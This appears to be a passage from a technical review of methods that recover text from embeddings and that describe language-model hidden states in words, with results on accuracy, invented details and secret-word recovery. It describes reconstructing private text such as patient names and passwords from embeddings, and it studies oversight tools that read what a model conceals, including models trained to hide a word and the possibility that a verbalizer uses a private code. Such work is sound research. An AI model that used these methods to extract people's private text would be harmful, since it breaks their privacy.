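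| 4 | 1.00 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | Painter and glass artist |

The second guess already has a similarity of 0.99 and captures the gist, but the day and the town are wrong, so a similarity of 0.99 doesn't guarantee that the details are right. The fourth guess differs from the third only by a comma, and even that changes the embedding.

Morris and colleagues tested vec2text on 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an embedding model from Google. The initial guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction, vec2text recovered 40.6% of the passages exactly, and keeping several candidates raised this to 92.0%. The embeddings were the same throughout, so the initial guesses failed because the first model didn't extract all the information the embeddings contained.

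The improvement depends on comparing embeddings. In a separate test, a corrector given the embedding of its last guess recovered 52.0% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, while one without this feedback recovered 4.2%. The starting point made little difference. After 20 rounds, the search recovered 50.0% of texts exactly when it began from random tokens and 51.6% when it began from the first model's guess.

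The method also recovers names that can't be guessed from the rest of the text. On clinical notes containing made-up patient names, it got 89% of full names right, up from 11% before correction. It reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly, and some of the errors were in names, such as "Arpson" for "Arntson".

### Longer texts, other subjects and newer models

The rate of exact recovery falls quickly as texts get longer. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, vec2text recovered 60.9% of texts exactly at about 32 tokens but only 8.0% at about 81. Some of this drop occurs because a longer text has more tokens to get right. If every token had the same independent chance of being right, a rate of 60.9% at 32 tokens would imply about 28% at 81. The actual rate is much lower, so accuracy per token must have fallen too, or the errors must be spread over more of the texts. Even at 81 tokens, vec2text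 still recovered most of the words, with a word overlap of 0.84.

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the main tests using the models Morris and colleagues had released. They got 94.0% exact matches on the GTR embeddings and 8.1% on the 81-token texts. This confirms the evaluation, but they did not repeat the training. They also found that an inverter can work poorly on texts whose length differs from that of its training texts. The released model for ada-002, trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, recovered only 4.8% of 32-token texts exactly. The 60.9% had come from an unreleased model trained on short texts.

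Results on unfamiliar kinds of text were less consistent. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for shared words and phrases, was 95.1 on short questions from Quora, almost the same as in the original paper, but only 8.6 on biomedical abstracts, compared with 22.8 in the original. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original tests used different versions of the model and sometimes as few as 90 texts.

They also tried passwords, which have little or no meaning. The ada-002 inverter recovered 36% of weak passwords exactly, 22% of medium ones and 4% of strong ones, without being trained on passwords, so the embedding must record more than meaning. The GTR inverter recovered none, and it remains unclear why.

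In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text on two newer commercial embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and retrained it on GTR-base for comparison. They tested it on 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows the percentage of texts that vec2text recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

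| Kind of text | OpenAI | Mistral | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

These figures are well below 92%, but they do not show that newer embeddings are safer. GTR-base also scored only 9.0% on Wikipedia here, because this version of the attack was weaker. It made at most five corrections, kept one candidate at a time and was trained on a different collection of texts. The same attack recovered more from both commercial models' embeddings than from GTR-base's. The high score on health-related instructions may come from stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which an inverter could produce with little information from the embedding. Elaasar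 and Lopes did not measure how often the inverter would succeed with no embedding or the wrong one.

Vec2text needs a new pair of models for every embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduces ZSinvert, which avoids this. An ordinary language model generates possible continuations of a text one token at a time, and ZSinvert keeps the candidates whose embeddings are closest to the target. The first prompt is "tell me a story", and later prompts request sentences similar to the best result so far. A correction model, trained once on results from a single embedding model, then combines the attempts into one text.

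On four embedding models, ZSinvert reached a word overlap of 0.50 to 0.60 for 32-token passages, compared with 0.99 for vec2text at its best. It comes closer to recovering the gist and some key words than the exact text. Zhang and colleagues also applied it to emails from the energy company Enron and used GPT-4 to judge whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original. GPT-4 classified more than 80% of the reconstructions as leaks for every embedding model, but a reconstruction that conveyed only the topic could have counted as a leak.

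### Capacity and noise

It may seem surprising that one vector can hold a whole sentence, but the numbers leave plenty of room. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes just under 15 bits, so any sequence of 32 tokens needs at most

32 × 15 = 480 bits.

An embedding from ada-002 has 1,536 dimensions. If each dimension held one usable bit, such as its sign, the vector would carry 1,536 bits, more than three times what is needed to encode the text. GTR-base, with 768 dimensions, would also have enough. Real sentences need far fewer than 15 bits per token because many of their words are predictable.

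The same reasoning helps to explain the effect of noise, which Morris and colleagues tested as a defence. They added an independent random number to each dimension of the GTR embeddings. Suppose the embedding has length 1 and the noise has standard deviation λ in each of the 768 dimensions. The noise vector then has a length of about λ√768 and is nearly at right angles to the embedding, so the noisy vector's cosine similarity to the original is about

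1 / √(1 + 768λ²).

Shannon's formula for a noisy channel also limits the information that can survive, to at most

(768 / 2) × log₂(1 + 1 / (768λ²)) bits.

| Noise λ | Similarity to original | Maximum information | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9996 | About 3,970 bits | Unchanged |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | About 1,460 bits | About 2% lower |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | About 70 bits | Close to zero |

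Adding noise to the embeddings at λ = 0.01 cut vec2text's BLEU score to 13% of its original value but barely affected search, which relies on coarser differences between texts than exact recovery does. For example, a similarity of 0.96 is enough to tell a text about Nabo Gass from one about tax law, but vec2text still got his birthday wrong at 0.99.

The noisy vector could still carry three times the 480 bits the text needs, so capacity alone does not explain the failure. The inverter had trained only on clean embeddings, and one trained on noisy embeddings might do better. ZSinvert reportedly still works at this noise level, though it recovers less of the wording even without noise. At λ = 0.1, by contrast, no method could recover arbitrary 32-token texts.

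Rounding has a similar effect. When Seputis and colleagues stored each dimension as an 8-bit number, BLEU on a set of debate arguments fell from 59.1 to 19.0, but search quality did not change. A rounded vector with 768 dimensions can still take 2⁶¹⁴⁴ different values, so the drop is probably also a readout gap.

### Can two prompts share a hidden state?

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that the function from prompts to last-token hidden states is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts give different hidden states. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random weights that a model starts training with. This result seems to settle the question of storage for language models.

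The proof covers models that generate text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a limited prompt length. Their components must be real-analytic, meaning smooth in a strong sense that common activation functions such as GELU satisfy. The initial weights must come from a continuous distribution, and training must consist of finitely many gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

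Take two prompts s and s′, and let r(s; θ) be the last hidden state for prompt s in a model with weights θ. The squared distance

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one choice of weights for which the two hidden states differ, which rules out the possibility that h is zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore have probability 0 of making the two prompts collide. They then show that a gradient step cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set without any, so training does not create collisions either. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the result holds for all of them at once.

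Someone could still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical starting vectors, but Nikolaou and colleagues found none among about five billion pairs of prompts in any model they tested. They counted two hidden states as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest hidden states were 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last.

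The theorem treats hidden states as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so at 16 bits each it can take 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, or about 17 bits per token. Beyond

65,536 / log₂(128,256) ≈ 3,862 tokens,

there are more possible prompts than hidden states, so some of them must collide. Most of those prompts are gibberish, and the limit may never matter for real text. But the proof cannot guarantee that a rounded hidden state identifies a long prompt.

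Nikolaou and colleagues also provide an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the model's weights and the hidden states of every position at one layer. For the nurse sentence, it would try first tokens until the model produced the observed hidden state at position 1, which identifies "The". It would then keep "The" fixed and search for "nurse" at position 2 in the same way. For T tokens and a vocabulary of size V, this takes at most T × V attempts, and a search guided by gradients needs far fewer. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states in an average of 28 seconds.

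The algorithm works because each position adds only one unknown token. With the last hidden state alone, it would have to recover the whole prompt at once. The theorem implies that this is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

They conclude that when a probe or inversion method fails, missing information is not the reason. That is true of exact hidden states if "information" means mutual information, and it counts against Dingeto's conclusion that specific facts are mostly absent from single hidden states. However, the theorem also applies to an untrained model with random weights. Two prompts can have different hidden states even if the model has learned nothing about what either means, and the difference may be too small or too complicated for any practical method to use.

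### What the last token gives back

The practical question is how much text a method can recover from the last hidden state with reasonable effort. Rep2Text, by Zhao and colleagues, trains a small network to convert that hidden state into several vectors that a second language model takes as input. The second model writes out the text and usually needs no training of its own.

For 16-token Wikipedia passages, word overlap ranged from 0.45 to 0.64, depending mostly on which model the hidden states came from. Using a larger model to write the text did not help much. On hidden states from Mistral 7B, overlap was 0.52 with a 3-billion-parameter model writing the text and 0.51 with a 72-billion-parameter model.

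Rep2Text can recover a passage's topic but get its details wrong. Given a passage about films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards, it produced one about the 80th and changed the number of films from 18 to 14. As texts get longer, its output loses the original wording before the topic. With Llama 3.1 8B, overlap with the original fell from about 0.60 at 8 tokens to 0.36 at 64. With a smaller Llama model, overlap was 0.30 at both 128 and 256 tokens, and some of that is probably chance, since long texts share many common words. The judge's topic score in the same test was still at least 0.68 out of 1.

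Zhao and colleagues also adapted vec2text to these hidden states, but the corrector, which had helped greatly with embeddings, did not help. After 50 rounds, overlap for Mistral stayed at 0.38, and for Llama it fell from 0.37 to 0.35. They suggest that comparing last-token hidden states gives the corrector less useful feedback than comparing embeddings.

In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) reports even lower recovery. He trained a decoder to reconstruct web text from the last token's hidden state at the last layer, limiting training to about 24 hours on an H100 graphics processor. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the decoder identified 34.8% of tokens in 16-token texts, 11.2% at 64 tokens and 5.3% at 512. For the older model BERT, recovery was about twice as high on mathematical web pages, where the wording is less varied, as on general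 text.

Badger's scores are not directly comparable with Zhao and colleagues', because he counts a token as correct only if it is in the right position. The last layer may also be a poor choice, since Rep2Text worked best around layers 10 to 15 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. But Badger's comparison with untrained models does not depend on either choice. At 512 tokens, his decoder recovered 5.0% of tokens from a small transformer trained to predict text, and 4.7% from the same transformer with random weights. Learning to predict the next token had hardly made the earlier text easier to recover. Badger argues that we should expect this, because predicting one token usually requires only a few of the earlier ones.

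### Vectors made to store text

Vectors designed to store text can hold far more. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) put one adjustable vector in front of a text and tuned it by gradient descent until an unchanged language model could reproduce the text from it. They counted a text length as successful if the model correctly predicted more than 99% of the tokens, given the vector and the correct text before each token.

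Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens from a novel using one vector. The result was the same for fan fiction published after the model's release, so the model had not simply memorised the texts. For random words, which it cannot predict from context, the limit was 792 tokens. On average, the model correctly predicted 1,094 more tokens of the novels with the vector than without it, about 28% of the 3,862-token maximum given by the counting argument.

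This shows that a suitable vector exists and that the model can decode it, but not that the model would ever produce such a vector while reading. Kuratov and colleagues already had each text and ran a separate optimisation to find its vector, which was an input to the model rather than one of its hidden states.

An autoencoder is a more natural comparison because it produces its vector in a single pass. It has an encoder that turns a text into a vector and a decoder that turns the vector back into text, trained together. Badger trained small autoencoders on 512-token texts. The best recovered 91.8% of the tokens and a transformer version recovered 43.3%, while his models trained for prediction or search recovered about 5%. How much text a method can recover from a vector therefore depends on the training objective as well as the vector's size.

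Even a vector made to store text can be hard for another model to decode. The autoencoder in *ReconSpan* (Li, 2026) recovered 70% of 8-token passages exactly but only 2% of 32-token ones. Vec2text reached 92% on embeddings that weren't designed for storage, but its first attempt was never exact. Li's decoder makes only one attempt, without a checking step.

Li then cut longer texts into chunks, represented each chunk with one vector, and trained Llama 3 8B to continue a text from these vectors. This reader sorted news articles into four topics with 74.3% accuracy, about the same as the original Llama given the articles themselves (72.6%). It predicted the last word of a passage correctly only 10.0% of the time, compared with 75.8% from the text and 5.5% for a reader given another passage's vectors. When Li's decoder first turned the vectors back into text, Llama scored 72.5% on this last-word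 task. That test encoded each chunk separately, so the vectors were not quite the same, but the result suggests that the reader's vectors contained the exact wording and that it had learned to extract little more than the topic.

### Recovering the input and reading the model

Privacy depends only on whether someone can recover the input. A thief who copies a database of embeddings may be able to reconstruct short documents from it, so Morris and colleagues recommend protecting embeddings as carefully as the text itself.

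Someone overseeing a language model usually has the input already. They also have the access that inversion requires, since vec2text and ZSinvert query the embedding model and SIPIT needs the weights. But they have no way to check a guess about anything other than the text. Vec2text can embed "The nurse gave Mr Alvarez 40 mg on Tuesday", compare the result with the target vector, and change "gave" to "did not give" if the two don't match. An overseer can't test the guess that the model doubts the nurse's record this way, because a doubt is not a text that the encoder can embed. Verbalizers trained to reconstruct the source text have the same limitation.

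In the rigged code tool case, a perfect inversion of Claude's hidden states would return the arithmetic problem and the tool's false answer of 492, but not 491, the answer the model had worked out itself before calling the tool. Running the model again on the recovered text would only reproduce the hidden states the investigator started with.

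## Models that describe hidden states in words

Unlike an embedding inverter, which can only produce text that someone might have given the model, a verbalizer can produce any description that fits in a sentence, such as "the model doubts the nurse's record". Verbalizers are harder to train because nobody has a large collection of hidden states with correct descriptions. Researchers instead train them to answer questions about the source text, to reproduce that text, or to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the hidden state. With all three methods, verbalizers usually get the theme of a text right but often get its names and numbers wrong. They do much better at identifying single words that a model has learned not to reveal.

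### Questions with known answers

Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced the question-answering approach in 2024 and called it LatentQA. They trained a language model to answer questions about hidden states taken from conversations in which the assistant was following a known instruction. In one example from their dataset, the user asks the assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The training question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics.

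LatentQA replaces the vector at a placeholder token with the hidden state. Karvonen and colleagues, who developed activation oracles from it, found that replacement made the vectors grow too large during training, so they add the hidden state instead. If h is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder and v is the hidden state to be read, the new vector is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖.

The formula uses only the direction of v, so the oracle can accept vectors of very different lengths. During training, the hidden states come from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took ten hours on one H100 GPU.

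Only one of the oracle's three training tasks, predicting neighbouring tokens, requires exact words. The questions about the assistant's instructions mostly concern persona and style, and the yes-or-no questions cover broad properties, such as whether a review is positive. Karvonen and colleagues added the tasks one at a time and tested the resulting oracles on different problems. Oracles trained on all three tasks did best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test.

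This kind of training can also teach an oracle to guess. Suppose that a hidden state v contains nothing about a patient's name, but that the correct answer in training is always a name. Training minimises the average of −log q(a | v), where q(a | v) is the probability that the oracle gives to the correct answer a. The best possible q equals the true probability p(a | v), and if v carries no information about the name,

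p(a | v) = p(a).

The oracle therefore does best by assigning each name a probability equal to its overall frequency in the training data. Its most likely answer is then a common name such as "Ms Smith", whoever the patient is.

Bauer and colleagues suspect that LatentQA's dataset has this problem, because many of its questions are about details that the hidden states may not contain. In their replacement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a model's written reasoning into two parts and writes a question about the second. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but the hidden states from the first part might contain the answer. The researchers also trained the oracle on text the model had written, gave it hidden states from five adjacent layers, and added those states at twice the strength.

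Together, these changes raised the oracle's score on their test suite from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions alone brought it to 0.310. A separate score for giving concrete answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. The score for avoiding invented details fell at first, apparently because the oracle was making more specific claims, but then rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Bauer and colleagues still describe the gains in capability as marginal and report that their oracles often make things up.

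They also found that an oracle's performance can depend heavily on how many hidden states it receives. When they asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last hidden state and 2.10 with the last fifty. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's when it answered the same question from the full text.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that, on such tasks, the oracles released by Karvonen and colleagues often give answers too vague to be proved wrong, and make confident errors when pushed to be specific. Many apparent successes may come from text inversion, in which the oracle infers the nearby text and answers from that. This is a natural strategy to learn, because predicting nearby tokens is a large part of the oracle's training.

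### Descriptions that must rebuild the vector

Natural language autoencoders need no questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale each hidden state h to length 1, then train the verbalizer and the reconstructor, whose output is ĥ, to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖².

The verbalizer is a full copy of the model under study. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer h came from. It takes the description as input, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) converts its vector at the last token into ĥ.

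At first, the verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received a hidden state in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with supervised training. They cut texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the hidden state at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the hidden state from the summary.

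The next stage of training uses reinforcement learning, because the error can't pass backwards through a choice of words as it can through ordinary layers. For each hidden state, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and training makes those that led to a smaller error more likely. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. The reward doesn't measure whether a description is true or even readable.

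The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average hidden state. A reconstructor that always returns h̄ scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The supervised start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning brought the Claude autoencoders to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors.

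A reconstructor can reach an FVE of nearly 0.7 without an accurate description of the hidden state. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor that received only the last twelve tokens of the source text. On hidden states from Qwen3-8B, this reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for one of their autoencoders. A verbalizer could therefore get much of its reward by quoting recent text.

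The Claude verbalizers sometimes quote, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that quotation does not dominate. They also checked whether the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

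Any one detail also has little effect on the FVE. Suppose the theme of a medical record accounts for 40% of the variance and the dose for 0.5%, and that these contributions add up. Naming the theme then raises the FVE by 0.40, while naming the correct dose raises it by 0.005. A description with an FVE of 0.7 could be missing sixty details of that size. The percentages are invented, but broad distinctions also accounted for more of the variance than fine ones in the simple networks that Saxe and colleagues analysed.

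### Themes and details in Claude's descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions are more reliable about themes than about specific details by running the Opus 4.6 verbalizer on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims in the descriptions that could be checked against the text, sorted them by how specific they were, and judged whether each was true. For a text about the historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, a claim about the theme was that it concerned such records, and a claim about an entity was that it mentioned a historical figure called Jungjong, the name of a Joseon king. Alleged quotations from the text were the most specific claims.

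The text supported claims about themes more often than claims about details. False claims were usually related to the text, like the mention of the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. A text on the subject could easily have cited this chronicle, so someone who read only the description would have no reason to doubt the claim. Haiku 4.5 occasionally makes mistakes as a judge, and the analysis did not measure whether claims about the model's own reasoning were accurate.

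The share of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, even though reconstruction improved greatly. Reinforcement learning therefore probably did not cause the models to invent details. Performance on a classification test also changed little, rising from 83% to 86% for the Opus 4.6 verbalizer.

Bazzani and Mossing's autoencoder for Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern. Given a notice about a Korean language programme that offered Cornell gift cards as a prize, its verbalizer described an event promoting Korean language and culture at a US university. It got the theme and the country right but wrongly named the University of California, Berkeley and Loyola University Chicago as the institutions. When the researchers penalised false claims throughout training, the verbalizer wrote vaguely of an academic event, "likely university setting", and named neither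 university.

Descriptions can be very informative about broad categories. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of an essay's author. With almost every phrasing of the question, it was more accurate when reading the autoencoder's descriptions than when reading the text. Claude Opus 4.8 could identify the period and the native language much better from the text alone, so the text did contain the clues. Qwen3-8B had apparently detected them but could not report them when asked.

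More training does not always help. Results on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at conveying a book's period and at naming a plausible method for a mathematics problem that the model had solved without written reasoning. The verbalizer may have dropped this information in favour of content that was more useful for rebuilding the vector.

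### Reconstructing the text before answering

When a question-answering verbalizer gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell whether it misread the hidden state or guessed badly about the question. Activation Verbalization through Preference Optimization (AVPO), a 2026 method by Zhao and colleagues, separates reading the hidden state from answering the question. An inverter first reconstructs the source text from a single hidden state at the last token. Another model, Qwen3-32B, then answers questions from the reconstruction alone.

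The texts have at most 64 tokens and come from six sources: Wikipedia, news, scientific papers, emotional or opinionated posts and reviews, users' messages to chatbots, and instructions from the LatentQA dataset. There are 165,760 texts for training and 1,560 for testing, each with one gist question and one detail question. A small network turns the hidden state into 64 vectors that the inverter reads as if they were words, and the inverter learns to write out the original text.

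In the next stage, preference training, the inverter writes eight reconstructions of each text. Each reconstruction gets a reward that combines its scores on the gist question (35%), the detail question (35%) and the overlap in names and numbers (30%). The inverter then learns to prefer the best reconstruction to the worst. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-4B, training only on the best reconstructions barely changed the gist score (0.254 to 0.257), while training on pairs of best and worst reconstructions raised it to 0.334.

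The table shows the scores for hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale from 0 to 1. UAV is an earlier question-answering verbalizer by some of the same researchers.

| Method | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes (no training) | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| SelfIE (no training) | 0.108 | 0.132 |
| Activation oracle | 0.380 | 0.465 |
| LatentQA | 0.422 | 0.527 |
| UAV | 0.454 | 0.531 |
| AVPO before preference training | 0.415 | 0.500 |
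| AVPO after four rounds | 0.593 | 0.624 |
| AVPO after four rounds, with Qwen3-4B as the inverter | 0.625 | 0.623 |

AVPO outperformed the other methods by a large margin. A 4-billion-parameter inverter did as well as one based on Llama itself. On hidden states from the larger Mistral Small 24B, the small inverter scored 0.637 on gist and 0.640 on detail, compared with 0.450 and 0.542 for the oracle.

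Some of this lead may come from how Zhao and colleagues trained and tested the methods. Qwen3-32B supplied the rewards for AVPO's preference training and also graded the final test, so the inverter could learn to produce text that this particular judge scores highly. The other methods had no such training. The reconstructions also became repetitive. Before preference training, repeated four-token sequences made up at least half the text in about 1% of each inverter's reconstructions. After four rounds, the figure was 28% for the Llama inverter and 37% for the small one.

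The oracle in the table also differs from the released ones. Zhao and colleagues trained it on their own questions and gave it only the last hidden state. In Bauer and colleagues' test, the oracle performed worse when it was limited to that state.

### Why detail scored higher than gist

Much of the gap between the oracle's scores on detail (0.465) and gist (0.380) probably comes from the questions, the answering model or the marking, though it seems to contradict the idea that gist is easier to read. AVPO had the same gap of 0.085 before preference training. Its inverter never sees a question, and Qwen3-32B answers both questions from the same reconstruction, so AVPO's gap must come from one or more of these sources.

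One of the test texts asks for a quiz about students' use of social media. The gist question, "What is the text mainly focused on?", contains no clues to the answer. The detail question, "What type of questions should the quiz include?", reveals that the text is about a quiz and leaves only a few likely answers. The correct answer, Likert scale questions, is a common choice for a survey.

The marking also makes gist questions harder, because the judge gives no points for a generic statement. "An awards ceremony took place" describes the gist of the text about the Directors Guild awards reasonably well, but would score at or near zero. A full gist answer contains several particulars, while most detail answers contain one, so gist answers are harder to get fully right, and partial credit only partly makes up for this. For example, a method that gets each particular right half the time, independently,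 would earn full marks on half of the questions that need one particular but only one in eight of those that need three.

The two scores also mix levels of content, since some detail questions ask about theme or tone, and neither score has a baseline. The comparison therefore cannot show that a hidden state reveals details more readily than gist.

### Names, ages and complaints

Zhao and colleagues' second test avoids most of these problems because it asks for specific attributes and includes a floor for comparison. It uses the 250 one-sentence summaries of fictitious patients' notes, which each give the patient's name, age, sex and main complaint. One summary describes Ms Montgomery, who is 44 and has had irregular periods for three years and increasing hot flashes for one. The first four columns of the table show percentages, and the last shows the judge's scores. An age counts as correct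 if it is within two years of the patient's age.

| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Age | Sex | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% | 33% | 99% | 0.52 |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 39% | 100% | 0.50 |
| UAV | 8% | 87% | 32% | 100% | 0.46 |
| AVPO before preference training | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% | 0.38 |
| AVPO after four rounds | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% | 0.51 |
| Question only | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% | 0.11 |

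The three older verbalizers identified the patient's sex almost perfectly, well above the 70% floor, but hardly ever got the name right. Each of the ten patients had 25 summaries, so always answering "Cleveland", one patient's name, would have been right about 10% of the time. None of the verbalizers reached that rate. For Ms Montgomery, LatentQA and UAV both answered "Ms. Smith".

The oracle's 99% rate of invented names may include few convincing ones, because the researchers counted initials and placeholders as inventions. In two of the three examples they print, the oracle answered "NAME_1", an obvious placeholder. In the third, it gave "Mrs. G" for a patient called Mrs Wicks.

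On a scale where 0 is the floor and 1 is a perfect score, the oracle gets 0.97 for sex, 0.46 for complaint, 0.16 for age and 0.01 for name. The scores broadly fall as the number of possible answers rises. The oracle reads all four attributes from the same hidden state, so the differences can't be explained by that state being unreadable in general. The test does not show whether the oracle does poorly on names because the hidden state doesn't store them or because the oracle fails to read them out.

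The verbalizers also had to name another finding from the summary, such as a medication or a second symptom. The older verbalizers scored between 0.01 and 0.04, and AVPO scored 0.12 after four rounds. For a 17-year-old with chest pain, the oracle's answer listed a sore throat, a fever of 38.5°C and treatment with warfarin, a blood thinner. None of these details was in the patient's record, although all are typical of medical records.

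AVPO usually left the name out instead of inventing one. Preference training raised its score for the complaint from 0.38 to 0.51, but lowered its accuracy from 49% to 27% on age and from 96% to 70% on sex. Few of the reward questions were about age or sex, so the training rarely rewarded the inverter for preserving them. In a separate test on harmful requests, its score for identifying what the user wanted rose from 0.64 to 0.77. The oracle scored 0.54, and the floor was 0.07.

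### Secret words

Verbalizers recover secret words far more often than names, although both are single items from a very large set of possibilities. The usual test for secret words is based on the party game Taboo and uses a model that has learned to give hints about its word without saying it.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B, each with a different word, and it identified the exact word 21% of the time. The best earlier method that used the model's internals was right 4% of the time. Bauer and colleagues raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% by keeping only words that appeared in at least eight of ten repeated answers, but only 19.4% of cases then had an answer.

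*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports the highest exact score, from a test of five secret words in altered versions of Qwen3-8B. An oracle trained on the original model recovered the exact word 93% of the time from hidden states that the altered models produced while writing hints. This was the easiest of five conditions, because a hint about the moon, for example, contains clues from which the oracle could guess the word. Recovery remained strong when the models wrote uninformative text, but was harder with models that had learned to refuse any request for the secret.

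Scores also depend on which tokens are read and how answers are graded. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, report 80% for Karvonen and colleagues' released oracle on the same twenty versions of Gemma. But they asked the models for hints, read a token at the start of the model's reply instead of the full sequence, and accepted related words such as "music" for "song". The increase from 21% to 80% therefore doesn't mean that the oracle improved.

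A much simpler method scored 73% on the same task. It searches a database of 26 million hidden states for those closest to the one being read, and a language model then guesses the word from the texts those states came from. Most of the oracle's success on this task may therefore require nothing more sophisticated than finding similar contexts. The oracle also had trouble with closely related concepts. Its AUC for detecting whether a text involved a given concept was 0.877 against all negative examples, but 0.756 against texts on a similar topic that avoided the concept.

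Natural language autoencoders can also recover secret words, even without being asked a question. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied released verbalizers to twelve models that were hiding "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions included the model's own word at 14–27% of token positions. On prompts that asked for the secret, they included the model's own word at 12–25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Models hiding different words processed identical text on these prompts, so text inversion can't explain the difference.

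A verbalizer can sometimes identify a word that an ordinary model is about to use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The verbalizer's description of the hidden state at the line break repeatedly mentioned "rabbit", the rhyme that the model went on to write. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's hidden state. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half of the time. The original description was wrong about the earlier text, however, because it quoted lines of verse that were not in the prompt.

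Training a model to keep a word secret probably makes that word unusually easy to read from its hidden states. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that training on a narrow subject biases a model's hidden states in ways that reveal it. Karvonen and colleagues tried to limit this effect by using ordinary chat for 90% of their secret-keeping models' training data. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, half or all of the data was about the secret, and linear probes could identify the hidden word even when the model answered unrelated questions. Ms Montgomery's name, which gets no such help from training, appears once, near the start of the sentence, and the model may not need it at the last token.

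Position also matters for secret words. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, descriptions of hidden states from the start of the assistant's reply mentioned the secret far more often than descriptions from elsewhere, and averaging hidden states over more tokens steadily reduced recovery. For six of the twenty words, their autoencoder did better with an earlier layer than with the layer it had been trained on.

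*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found that oracles did worse when they trained on hidden states from the model that was keeping the secret. For models that gave hints and had trained only on the secret-word task, the ordinary oracle recovered the exact word 94% of the time across all conditions. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret recovered it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. Linear probes could still find the word inside these oracles, so the information had reached them. They may have learned to ignore the secret because it was present throughout their training but was not the answer to the questions.

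## Telling a recovered detail from an invented one

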